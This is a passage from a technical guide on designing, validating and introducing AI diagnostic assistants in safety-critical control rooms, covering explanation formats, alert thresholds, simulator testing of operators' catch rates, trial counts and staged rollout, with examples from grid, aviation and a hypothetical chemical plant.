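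The best format for an AI explanation seems to depend on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice and was wrong. Text was the most misleading format for participants with no AI experience, who switched to the AI's wrong answer in 73.3% of these cases. Participants with AI experience switched in only 36.9% of cases with text, but in 59.0% with bar charts. An experienced operator may still be new to AI, so job experience alone doesn't determine which format to use.

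*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was unreliable. In the same research, wrong text combined with a wrong picture was especially misleading, but people questioned the AI when the text and the picture conflicted. A plant can reveal such conflicts by showing the assistant's text beside a trend taken directly from an independent instrument. A chart that the assistant selected to support its own diagnosis would not reveal them.

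The most useful reason to display is therefore one that could prove the diagnosis wrong. An operator who reads "If the sensor has drifted, the pressure difference should be steady" can check the pressure difference and discover a mistake in seconds, whereas "The sensor has drifted before" gives them nothing to check. Engineers need different explanations, for example to find out why a model fails on one kind of valve. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* places explanations for users under human factors and explanations for developers under AI assurance.

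### When to show the advice

The assistant can show its advice immediately, after a delay, on request, or after operators have made their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested the last three as ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In the delayed version, participants waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, which gave them time to form their own idea. In the on-request version, they clicked a button to see the suggestion. In the third version, they made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it.

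The table shows the estimated time each choice would take at the invented plant, based on the same shift and upset as the workload calculations (5 minutes per fault with the assistant's advice, 9 without it). The percentages are shares of the time available.

| When the advice appears | Work in an average shift | Work in the upset | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 min (14%) | 50 min (83%) | High, since it takes the least effort |
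| After 30 seconds, with the operator waiting | 110 min (15%) | 55 min (92%) | Poor under time pressure |
| On request, if operators ask for half of it | 140 min (19%) | 70 min (117%) | Good, because operators choose |
| After a full diagnosis, plus 1 minute to compare | 200 min (28%) | 100 min (167%) | Poor; participants in the 2021 study disliked deciding first |
| At once, with a 2-minute check on dangerous faults | 106 min (15%) | 54 min (90%) | Better, if operators agree that those faults deserve it |

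The last row assumes three dangerous faults in the average shift and two in the upset.

Asking operators for a full diagnosis first gives the most independent second opinion. Operators have plenty of time for this on a quiet shift, but not enough during the upset. It would also fail for the flooding column, where operators must cut the feed within six minutes but take nine to respond unaided. If the assistant gives advice only on request, overloaded operators may not think to ask, and nobody asks about a fault they haven't noticed. The assistant should therefore always announce that it has found a fault, even if it withholds the diagnosis.

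A plant should not copy the 30-second message. The delay was there to make people think, and operators who discover that the assistant is not actually processing anything during it will have reason to doubt its other messages.

### Checks that operators cannot skip

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. Requiring people to decide before they see the advice reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment. But the most effective designs were often those participants found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

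A forced check can make people rely more on the AI when no check is required. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from the AI's invented content, and participants relied on the AI more once the requirement was gone. Their comments suggest that they found the extra work too much and saved effort when they could. An operator who has just completed three forced checks might likewise accept the fourth recommendation without checking it.

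That paper recommends forcing a check only when the AI does not display high confidence. This would reduce interruptions, but it would not force a check on the confident errors that operators most need help with. In a hazardous plant, the decision to force a check should depend on what would happen if the advice were wrong.

In the invented plant, the assistant could withhold its advice on the column's level until an operator has typed in the pressure difference and whether it is rising. A tick box would be quicker, but operators could tick it without looking. The system can compare a typed value with the instrument reading, and mismatches would show that crews are bypassing the check. The check must delay only the advice, because locking the feed valve as well could stop operators from taking the right action.

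At two minutes for each of three faults a shift, the check would take 73 hours over 730 shifts a year (3 × 2 × 730 ÷ 60). If it raised the catch rate on dangerous faults from 40% to 70%, operators would miss 33 of the 110 wrong recommendations a year on these faults, instead of 66. That is about two hours of checking for each extra dangerous error caught, which is worthwhile, but the 70% is an assumption. If crews in the simulator type the value and still follow the wrong advice, the plant should remove the check, because operators would have good reason to resent it.

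### Setting an alert threshold

An AI that watches for faults has to examine many normal cases to find a few real ones. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a real fault, and the AI detects 99% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases. The share of its alerts that are real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the AI found every fault, the share would still be about 9%, because nearly all the alerts come from the much larger number of normal cases. The designer has to reduce the false flags, usually by raising the threshold at which the AI gives an alert. Suppose that a stricter threshold detects 90% of faults and flags 0.1% of normal cases. For 100,000 cases, the results are:

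| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Real faults missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alerts | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 47% |
| Time spent on false alerts, at 2 minutes each | 33 hours | 3 hours |

The sensitive threshold finds nine more faults, but operators who have looked into ten alerts and found nothing learn that ignoring the next one saves two minutes and usually does no harm. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If operators did the same here, they would respond to more real faults at the strict threshold (about 43 of the 90 flagged) than at the sensitive one (about 9 of the 99 flagged). The gap would probably be smaller with real operators, who can also look at other readings.

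Graded alerts allow a system to keep both thresholds. In this example, cases above the strict threshold produce 190 alerts that interrupt the operator, and almost half are real. Cases between the two thresholds produce another 908, of which only 9 (1%) are real. These can go on a silent list that someone reads when there is time. This fits the NRC's advice that an alert should be no more intrusive than the operator's need to attend to it warrants. In a 1988 experiment, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that alerts showing how likely an event was could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

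The right threshold also depends on the harm that a missed fault would do. If *q* is the probability that a case is real, *M* the cost of missing a fault and *F* the cost of a false alert, interrupting the operator is worthwhile when:

q > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a fault costs 5 times as much as checking a false alert, *q* must exceed 17%, but if it costs 50 times as much, 2% is enough. The silent list, at 1%, would not justify an interruption even at the higher ratio. The formula treats each alert separately, so it leaves out how a false alert worsens the operators' response to the next one. A plant should therefore set its thresholds somewhat higher than the formula gives, and count all interrupting alerts towards its alarm-rate limits.

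### GridOptions at TenneT

Grid operators prevent congestion, which occurs when power flows exceed what lines and other equipment can safely carry. According to Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, operators usually explore solutions by hand, drawing on experience, and verify them in simulations. Each possible action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to choose it. A display in any control room could usefully show this figure, so that operators know how much time they have for checking.

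The GridOptions tool at the Dutch operator TenneT was among the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. It forecasts congestion up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to relieve it by switching the grid. Operators see the congested hours first, then compare strategies, and can open a drawing of a substation to see the exact switching. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that presenting evidence for and against several options uses operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The reasoning is sound, because an operator who has to compare options can't simply accept whatever the tool proposes.

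*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) did not test that claim. The evaluation included all eight senior operators who used the tool. They scored an average of 90 out of 100 for completing tasks, and their trust was moderate, at 69. Three of them also rated usability at 92 and workload at 0, but two of those three had been chosen because they did especially well in the earlier tasks. A workload of zero suggests that the test did not resemble a difficult shift. The tool also never proposed a poor solution during the test, so the evaluation could not show how many poor solutions operators would catch.

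A later design study by Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos asked senior and regional operators to think aloud in two sessions in the control room. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have time but the forecasts disagree, while close to real time they know the problem but have to act quickly. GridOptions served only part of this range. It gave operators recommendations, but they could not tell it what they knew or ask it to rework a plan. Koster's master's thesis with TenneT, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), makes the same criticism of current tools.

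The proposed changes give operators a different way to steer the tool in each period.

| Period | What the operator tells the tool | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Search only this region, and take less than five minutes | Quick options, from which the operator picks one plan |
| Same day | Keep this substation's switching fixed and optimise the rest | Plans that build on one another, and an alert when conditions pass their limits |
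| Day ahead | Test the plan for one weather forecast against another | Plans for different forecasts, or one that works for several |

The prototype puts all three periods on one timeline that extends to 48 hours ahead. The top panel shows forecast congestion in red and yellow, the middle panel shows the strategies the operator has saved, and the bottom panel tracks the calculations the operator has requested. The bottom panel is needed because steering creates extra work, and a crew could soon have more results than it can compare. The study reports no test of the prototype with operators, so its benefits are still a hypothesis.

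In the invented plant, an operator who has checked the level sensor could likewise tell the assistant that the sensor is working and ask for a new diagnosis. The rejection would then give the assistant useful information, and asking again might take less time than starting again unaided. But an operator who wrongly rules out the true cause would get a new diagnosis that agrees with the mistake. The display should therefore keep the operator's assumption in view and show any reading that contradicts it.

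Mussi and colleagues note that rescheduling one train can spread delays across a dense railway network, so a recommendation has to show its effects beyond where the disruption began. *Designing the interaction with Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, a systematic review for railway applications, identifies alarm floods as a problem, along with complex recommendations that operators must interpret and rely on under time pressure. It also finds that designers have much less clear guidance on interaction with operators than on the underlying AI. That may explain why a tool can have a good algorithm but give users no way to respond to its recommendations.

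### Assistants that answer in sentences

Control rooms may soon have assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. *Co-Simulation Meets AI*, a presentation from the US energy laboratory NLR, describes eGridGPT, a language model adapted for grid control rooms. eGridGPT is meant to improve guidance and decision support, but the presentation gives no results from operators.

Such an assistant is convenient when operators don't know which of a hundred screens holds the answer. But it can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so operators can't use hesitant or clumsy wording as a warning sign, as they might with a colleague who is guessing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long text explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

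Written answers also take time to read. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 240-word answer for each of the 10 faults in the upset would add 10 minutes. The crew's work would rise from 50 minutes to the full 60 it has available, not counting time spent typing questions. The NRC recommends that explanations start brief and let operators ask for more. In an upset, the first answer could give only the likely fault, the instrument reading that would disprove it and the time left to act. Longer conversations are better suited to quiet periods, such as when a crew wants to understand a diagnosis from the previous shift.

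Operators must also be able to tell the assistant's statements from measurements. The NRC wants displays for automation to use the same names, symbols and conventions as the rest of the control room, but it also wants simulated output to look clearly different, for example through a blinking "Simulation" symbol. A plant can do both by using the same equipment names and units everywhere and giving AI-generated content its own panel and marking. Forecasts should have a different line style from recorded trends. Any number in an answer should come directly from the instrument, with the time of the reading, because a value the model writes may be old or wrong.

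The assistant's wording needs as much care as its numbers. "The column level is normal" looks like a reading, even when the only level sensor reads high and the assistant has concluded that the sensor is faulty. "Level sensor reads high; the assistant suspects drift; pressure difference not yet checked" is almost as short, and it shows the operator what to check before accepting the advice.

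## Testing the system with operators before release

A display that reads "pressure difference not yet checked" gives operators a good reason to check it. To find out whether they do, the plant must test the assistant with operators, and it should do this before the assistant is used in the control room.

### Why accuracy on test data is not enough

A vendor measures a model's accuracy by running it on recorded cases and counting the correct answers. No operator acts on those answers, so the figure leaves out how often operators catch the model's errors (the catch rate) and how often they override its correct answers (the needless override rate). Both rates also affect how often the operator and AI together diagnose a fault correctly. The figure can also leave out time. If an operator has six minutes to cut the feed to a flooding column, a correct answer may count even if it arrives after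 that.

A warning can be early and correct but still be of little use to operators. The European project SafeTeam worked on a tool that warns Airbus A320 crews when their landing approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise such approaches themselves and know how to respond. SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), which gives the UK aviation regulator's view of the tool, suggests that it would be nice to have but would not contribute to pilots' initial decisions. The pilots' account isn't enough to settle whether the tool would help, since unstable approaches still contribute significantly to runway incidents. A simulator study could settle this by measuring whether crews with the tool correct the approach earlier than crews without it.

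Some tests of the AI alone come much closer to the real job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) bases its assessment on the regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers, and expert instructors help judge the AI. The paper argues that academic versions of the task are often simpler than real operations. Its method can show whether an AI controls traffic to a trainee's standard. A plant or control centre that keeps people in charge also needs to know how well those people supervise the AI.

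### From walk-throughs to validation

The first tests should be cheap enough to repeat after every design change. In a walk-through, operators go through a fault step by step using drawings or a mock-up, and explain what they would look at and do. This can reveal, for example, that the pressure difference is shown two screens away from the advice about the column. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places walk-throughs at the early prototype stage, before the repeated trials that lead up to a full demonstration in a realistic simulation.

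A part-task trial tests one part of the job on its own. Ten operators could each judge the system's recommendations for 40 recorded faults on a laptop in an afternoon, which would give the team 400 decisions to analyse. But they would have no other alarms to deal with and no colleague asking for help. If they miss many wrong recommendations even under these conditions, the team should change the design. If they catch most of them, the team still has to find out whether they would do so during an upset.

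Full simulation includes the rest of the operator's job, so it can reveal problems that smaller tests can miss. In March 2025, four air traffic controllers in Madrid tried CODA, a system that predicts when a controller will be overloaded and proposes handing some flights to an AI. They worked through traffic that rose steadily, fell steadily or came in two sudden bursts. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports better vigilance and situation awareness and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic, but no significant change in mental workload, partly because the controllers had to monitor the flights they had handed over and were still learning the system. A trial with four people is too small to estimate the size of these effects, but it is enough to show designers that controllers still have to pay attention to delegated flights.

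Integrated system validation comes last and tests whether the finished design meets its requirements, whereas earlier trials help the team improve the design. The NRC prefers that the team first check whether the displays and controls provide everything operators need according to the task analysis, and whether they follow human factors guidelines. The team should correct any significant faults found in these checks before crews take part in validation.

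### Participants and equipment

The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, but they may work for the same employer as the designers. The NRC wants participants who resemble the plant's real operators in qifications, experience and age. Trainers and engineers are not suitable substitutes, nor are crews that managers picked because they perform well. Participants should get much the same training as plant staff, until their performance stops changing noticeably between runs, but they should not practise the test scenarios. The Madrid controllers had apparently not reached that point, so more practice might have reduced their workload.

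The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays that no scenario needs, because operators have to find the right display among them. Data delays, noise and lighting should match those in the plant. The team should connect the exact version of the AI model that it plans to install, because a test with scripted answers will not reveal how the model behaves when readings change quickly.

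A small plant can run out of operators who are eligible for the validation. The NRC excludes anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and wants a pilot study of the test with people who won't take part in the validation. Suppose the invented plant has five crews of two. If two crews help with the walk-throughs and laptop trials and a third does the pilot study, only two are left for the validation. The plant should therefore reserve its crews for the validation from the start, and use retired operators or staff from a sister plant for the earlier work. The designers would then get less advice from the people who will use the assistant, so the plant may prefer to have one crew advise them and leave that crew out of the validation.

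### Scenarios in which the AI fails

The scenarios need to cover more than right and wrong advice.

| The assistant is | Example | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | It names a sticking cooling valve | Accept the advice without losing time |
| Wrong | It blames a drifting sensor while the column fills | Check the pressure difference and cut the feed |
| Uncertain | It gives two faults almost equal confidence | Find a reading that distinguishes them |
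| Late | Its right diagnosis appears after five of the six minutes | Act on their own diagnosis before then |
| Silent | It gives no alert when a pump loses suction | Notice the fault on the ordinary displays |
| Lost | It stops working halfway through an upset | Notice that it has stopped, and continue without it |

The NRC warns against relying too much on scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or are likely to end well. It asks for scenarios with high workload, sudden changes in workload and, as far as possible, night work. It also asks for problems that the procedures don't fully cover, such as a ruptured tube in a reactor's steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs, slight changes in pressure and level, have other plausible causes. An AI could misread them too, and the crew would then have to question its diagnosis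 as well as make their own.

When testers show operators wrong recommendations, they should use errors the model made on its test data. Invented errors may be too easy to spot or of a kind the model never makes. The errors should also involve different equipment, because crews will soon learn to distrust level sensors if every error concerns one.

Crews who know they are testing an AI are likely to look for failures. The best way to reduce this is to keep the error rate realistic. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time in the plant, each crew could see 60 recommendations over two days, three of them wrong. Showing crews only 12 recommendations with three wrong would be much faster, but they would start checking everything, and their catch rate would be a poor guide to normal operation. Some sessions should contain no errors, and the timing of errors and faults should vary. In two scenarios of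 the formaldehyde study by Amazu and colleagues, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, so a participant who noticed this once could have been ready the next time.

The briefing should describe the assistant's limits as the normal training does, without saying how many errors to expect. Crews shouldn't discuss the scenarios with colleagues who haven't taken part yet. Testers can also reveal a planted error, for example by leaning forward just before it appears, so the tester in the room should not know which recommendations are wrong. Analysts should report the first planted error separately from later ones, because a crew that has just caught one is likely to check more carefully for a while.

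### Measures and pass marks

The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which decide whether the team can accept the design, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the results. The invented plant could divide its measures like this:

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task result | Simulator log | Pass if the column does not flood |
| Time margin | Six minutes minus the time the crew takes to cut the feed | Pass if at least one minute remains |
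| Catch rate | Share of planted wrong recommendations that crews correct | Pass if the test shows at least 70% on dangerous faults |
| Needless override rate | Share of right recommendations that crews reject | Pass if it is no more than 2% |
| Workload | Ratings after each run and the share of time occupied | Diagnostic; compare with runs without the assistant |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the plant's condition | Diagnostic |

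A pass mark can come from an engineering requirement, such as the six minutes. Where no requirement exists, the NRC also allows comparison with an existing system or with many earlier systems, or a standard set by experts. Grading participants against each other is useful for research but not for setting a pass mark. Amazu and colleagues classed the fastest quarter of recoveries as optimal, the next quarter as good and the rest as poor, so half the participants are rated poor however well the system works. Their separate ranking of outcomes, from a safe plant to an overheated reactor, would make a better pass mark.

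Average test results need a safety margin because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test. Suppose crews take 4.5 minutes on average to cut the feed, with a standard deviation of 0.75 minutes. If the times are normally distributed, about 2% of responses take longer than six minutes. If the standard deviation in the plant is one minute, the share rises to almost 7% with the same average.

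Testing operators both with and without the assistant shows what difference it makes. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots each went through three flight situations twice, once with a cockpit assistant from the European project JARVIS and once without it. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, researchers recorded the pilots' decisions and used eye tracking to see how they divided their attention, but had not finished analysing the data when the article appeared. Comparing each pilot's runs with and without the assistant prevents differences in skill between pilots from distorting the results. But participants know what to expect the second time they face a situation, so half should start with the assistant and half without it.

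Testing an AI against a simpler tool, as well as against no advice, can show whether the AI does better than the simpler tool. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a trial in which eight experienced air traffic controllers worked with a conflict detector alone, then with added advice from an AI trained on controllers' decisions, and with added advice from a method based on expert judgement. If both kinds of advice helped equally, there would be little reason to do the extra work of assuring a learned model. SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, had not yet released any results.

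### Freezing the simulator to measure situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. Testers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. In the invented plant, they might ask one question about each part of situation awareness: whether the column's level is rising, what is causing the alarm and what will happen in the next five minutes if nobody acts.

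The method can identify operators who feel well informed but are wrong, which a questionnaire about their own awareness can't do. Critics object that it measures memory. An operator who doesn't remember the pressure difference may know exactly which screen shows it, and that may be all the job requires. Two operators may also share the work so that each knows only part of the situation, but together they know enough.

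Pausing a run to ask questions can also direct operators' attention to something they had missed. In early experiments with fighter pilots, Endsley found that up to three stops of up to two minutes did not measurably change performance. Still, if testers ask about the pressure difference before the crew has decided whether to follow the assistant's advice, they may prompt a check that the crew would otherwise have skipped, and so hide the failure they wanted to detect. They should ask about it only after that decision, or use separate runs to measure the catch rate.

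An alternative by Durso and colleagues leaves the screens on and measures how quickly operators answer. Operators get credit for knowing where to look, but answering adds work when they are busy. Endsley's 2021 review of studies using the two methods favoured freezing, though she was assessing her own method. A plant can reasonably use either as a diagnostic measure. If a crew answers poorly but still cuts the feed in time, it has passed the task, but the poor answers suggest it may not cope with a slightly different fault. With either method, crews with and without the assistant should get the same questions.

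### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the plant wants 95% confidence that operators catch at least 90% of wrong recommendations. If their true catch rate were only 90%, the probability that they would catch every error in *n* independent trials would be 0.9ⁿ. The team needs enough trials to bring this down to 5% or less:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052, but 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So 29 trials without a miss are enough. If the team allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss to that of none, and needs 46 trials:

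0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

The numbers rise quickly with the catch rate that the plant wants to demonstrate.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good crews can easily fail such a test. Operators with a true catch rate of 95% would get through 29 trials without a miss only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). With a true rate of 99%, they would pass 75% of the time. If the plant instead chose 46 trials and allowed one miss, operators with the 99% rate would pass 92% of the time.

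The team has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it plans 29 trials, sees one miss and then extends the test to 46, operators with a true catch rate of 90% have about a 7% chance of passing instead of less than 5%.

Showing that the needless override rate is below 2% takes more trials, because crews would have to accept 149 correct recommendations without rejecting any. These trials are easier to collect, since each crew sees 57 correct recommendations in the two-day test.

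All these numbers assume that the trials are independent, and repeated trials by one crew are not. The two operators bring the same training and habits to every trial. If they never open the pressure screen, they may miss three errors for the same reason. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that the results are worth is:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

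Here *m* is the number of trials per crew and *r* is how strongly results within a crew are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ten crews each face three wrong recommendations and *r* is 0.3, the 30 trials count as about 19 independent trials (30 ÷ 1.6). If the crews catch every error, the trials demonstrate a catch rate of about 85%, rather than the 90% that 30 independent trials would demonstrate. If *r* were 1, the trials would count as only ten and demonstrate a catch rate of about 74%.

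The plant would need 16 crews to reach 29 effective trials with three errors per crew. Few plants have that many, and crews can't operate the plant while they are in the simulator. The European trials were also small. If each participant had faced one wrong recommendation and caught it, the trials would have demonstrated a catch rate of at least 47% for the four controllers in Madrid, 69% for the eight controllers in the conflict trial and 87% for the 21 pilots.

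The invented plant has five crews who each face three errors, giving 15 trials that are equivalent to about nine independent ones. That is just enough to demonstrate a 70% catch rate if nobody misses an error, which is why the pass mark is no higher. The plant could ask sister sites for more crews if they use the same displays and procedures. It could also rely less on the operators, for example by installing the conventional trip that cuts the feed. It shouldn't run the flooding column scenario 29 times and claim a catch rate for wrong advice in general, because those trials would cover only one kind of error.

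### A cockpit assistant for startled pilots

Professional pilots had already tried the prototype for lone pilots in a simulator when Kirwan reviewed it. *FOCUS*, a 2024 conference paper by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes how the assistant tries to help a pilot after a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. A green light brightens and dims to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates like a calm heartbeat. The assistant also draws boxes around instruments that the pilot has neglected, and removes each box once an eye tracker detects that the pilot has looked there.

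Five professional pilots, each flying alone, tested the assistant in an A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. They didn't know which startling events to expect. In one scenario, lightning struck on the final approach and disconnected the automation. In the other, cargo came loose after take-off and forced the nose up, but only three pilots flew this one because time ran out. The assistant could not yet detect that a pilot was startled, so an experimenter did this behind the scenes.

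The lightning startled and surprised the pilots, who gave average ratings of 7.0 out of 10 for startle and 7.6 for surprise. They found the boxes useful, and one pilot missed a change in speed until a box appeared for it. But the eye tracker repeatedly failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading and at their alignment with the runway, so those boxes stayed red. More boxes appeared as pilots neglected other instruments, and some pilots no longer knew where to look first. No pilot noticed the vibrating wristband during the exercise. Several pilots had trouble following the breathing light while dealing with the failures, and none found the display of their heart rate useful.

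Overall, the pilots welcomed the assistant but were unsure whether it reduced the effects of startle. The trial couldn't resolve this because it included no comparison flights without the assistant. The trial was much better at finding design faults, and it revealed that the eye tracker's errors would fill the main flight display with red boxes in an emergency. A laboratory test of the eye tracker might have revealed the errors, but not their effect on the display.

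Kirwan credits the later requirements review, rather than the simulator trial, with the changes to the design. One change was to use sound to direct the pilot's attention, which could reduce reliance on the crowded display. The team also considered how to help pilots keep an overview of the whole emergency and whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts. It added workload measures, decided to search systematically for ways the assistant could fail, and planned a second round of simulations. This order of work was sensible for a prototype, but the assistant would still need to be validated with far more pilots before an airline used it.

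### Human readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale that NASA developed. A system can score well on that scale before anyone has tested whether people can use it. ANSI/HFES 400, a 2021 standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, therefore defines nine human readiness levels to use alongside NASA's scale. Level 4 includes part-task testing, and level 6 requires a mature design demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting. At level 7, representative users test the system with its actual hardware and software in its operational environment. Level 9 means successful use in operation, with continued monitoring of how the people and the system perform.

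The scale's main advantage is that managers can understand it quickly. If an assistant is at technology readiness level 8 but human readiness level 4, managers can see that the software is nearly finished but the work with operators is not. A project can also require a certain level before it releases the next payment, which gives the human factors team some influence over the schedule.

Critics of technology readiness levels have long objected that one number hides too much, and the same objection applies here. In FOCUS, pilots had used the boxes in a simulator, several had struggled to follow the breathing guide, and startle detection did not exist. A single level for the whole assistant would hide these differences. The levels are also ranks rather than measurements, so averaging them makes no sense. They mainly record which work the team has completed, so a simulation with five friendly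 participants can receive the same level as one with 16 typical crews. Retraining an AI model can also invalidate the tests on which its level was based.

The hypothetical plant can still use the scale if it rates each function separately and puts the evidence next to each rating. Advice on sticking valves might be at level 6 while advice on the column is at level 4. The plant should use the lower rating to decide whether to release the advice on the column, but it need not delay the other functions.

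### What a simulator can't reproduce

A two-day test cannot reproduce habits that form over months. Each crew sees 60 recommendations in the test, but about 2,900 in a year at the plant if five crews share the work equally. By then, operators have had many chances to skip a check without harm. Testers can compensate slightly by planting the first error after a long run of correct recommendations. But experienced crews may also have learned which faults the assistant gets wrong, so their catch rate might not fall. The test cannot show which effect will be stronger.

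Rare failures are difficult to simulate because there are few examples to copy. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing systems that detect conflicts between aircraft, notes that dangerous events are scarce in public data. Developers therefore have to construct scenarios with experts' help, and a gap remains between these scenarios and real incidents. Experts can plant only the failures they think of, but a model may also fail under combinations of conditions that neither its developers nor the testers foresaw. A perfect score on the planted errors does not cover those failures.

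Simulator tests also lack commercial pressure. The NRC gives the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety as an example of a limitation that applicants should document. An operator who cuts the feed in the plant may lose a day's production, which isn't at risk in the simulator, and the assistant's diagnosis of a drifting sensor gives the operator a convenient reason to keep going. To add some of this pressure, testers can script a telephone call in which a production manager asks whether the shutdown is necessary. Operators will still know that no product is at stake and that people are watching them, so if crews hesitate to shut down even under these conditions, the plant has a strong reason to delay the release.

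## Bringing the system into service and watching it in use

Production pressure and months of habit start to affect operators only once the assistant is in service. The plant should therefore introduce the assistant in reversible stages and keep measuring how operators use it.

### Introducing the assistant in stages

The first stage is silent running. The assistant diagnoses real faults, but operators don't see its answers and diagnose the faults themselves, as before. Engineers later compare both diagnoses with what maintenance technicians find. The invented plant has 40 faults a day, so 30 days produce 1,200 diagnoses from the assistant, enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 1.2 percentage points. Only 180 of these concern dangerous faults, so the margin for those is about 3.2 points after 30 days and 1.8 after 90.

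Silent running also gives cleaner evidence than the later stages, when a technician who has seen the assistant's diagnosis may open the level sensor first because the assistant named it. During silent running, operators diagnose the same faults unaided, which shows how much the assistant could add.

A plant should not rely on the vendor's figures, as a study at a Michigan hospital shows. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients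 with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians.

Some plants install new displays early so that operators can get used to them. The NRC warns that people may then use a display that isn't working yet, and wants its state clearly marked. During silent running, keeping the assistant's answers out of the control room is safer. The plant still needs a rule for what to do if the silent assistant reports a dangerous fault that the crew seems to have missed. An engineer could check the readings and call the control room, then exclude that case from the comparison.

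| Stage | What operators get | Move forward when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 90 days | Nothing | Engineers know the accuracy for each kind of fault, and it is at least 80% for all of them | Engineers can't explain a group of errors; they return the model to the vendor |
| Advice on the 17 ordinary faults in a shift | A diagnosis and a recommended response | Over 60 days, operators catch at least 60% of wrong recommendations and reject at most 2% of right ones | The catch rate is below 38% over 30 days |
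| Advice on the 3 dangerous faults as well | The same, but with the response hidden until operators have chosen their own | Over 90 days, operators catch at least 70% of wrong recommendations on these faults | The catch rate on these faults is below 50% over 90 days |
| Action after approval, for easily reversible responses | A button that carries out the response | This is the last stage | Operators can't reverse a wrong action in time |

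The 38% threshold comes from the earlier formula for joint accuracy. When the assistant is 95% accurate and operators needlessly override it 2% of the time, operators who catch less than 38% of its wrong recommendations make the joint results worse than the assistant's alone. For dangerous faults, there are only about 27 wrong recommendations in 90 days, so chance affects the measured catch rate more. Crews with a true catch rate of 70% would score below 50% about 1% of the time, and crews with a true rate of 40% would do so about 86% of the time.

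The old displays should stay in place from the second stage on. They serve as a backup while the plant finds problems with the new ones, and the NRC cites research showing that people under stress often prefer the displays they know. But two sets of displays can give different values for the same quantity. One operator may also work from the assistant while the other works from the alarm list, so the plant should test how such a pair decides together. The NRC expects a plant to watch the first weeks of operation for such teamwork problems and for old habits that are wrong on the new equipment.

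### What operators need to learn

In their joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that training may need to cover how to identify an AI failure, take control from the AI or correct it, and restore it. They leave the plant to decide what the training contains.

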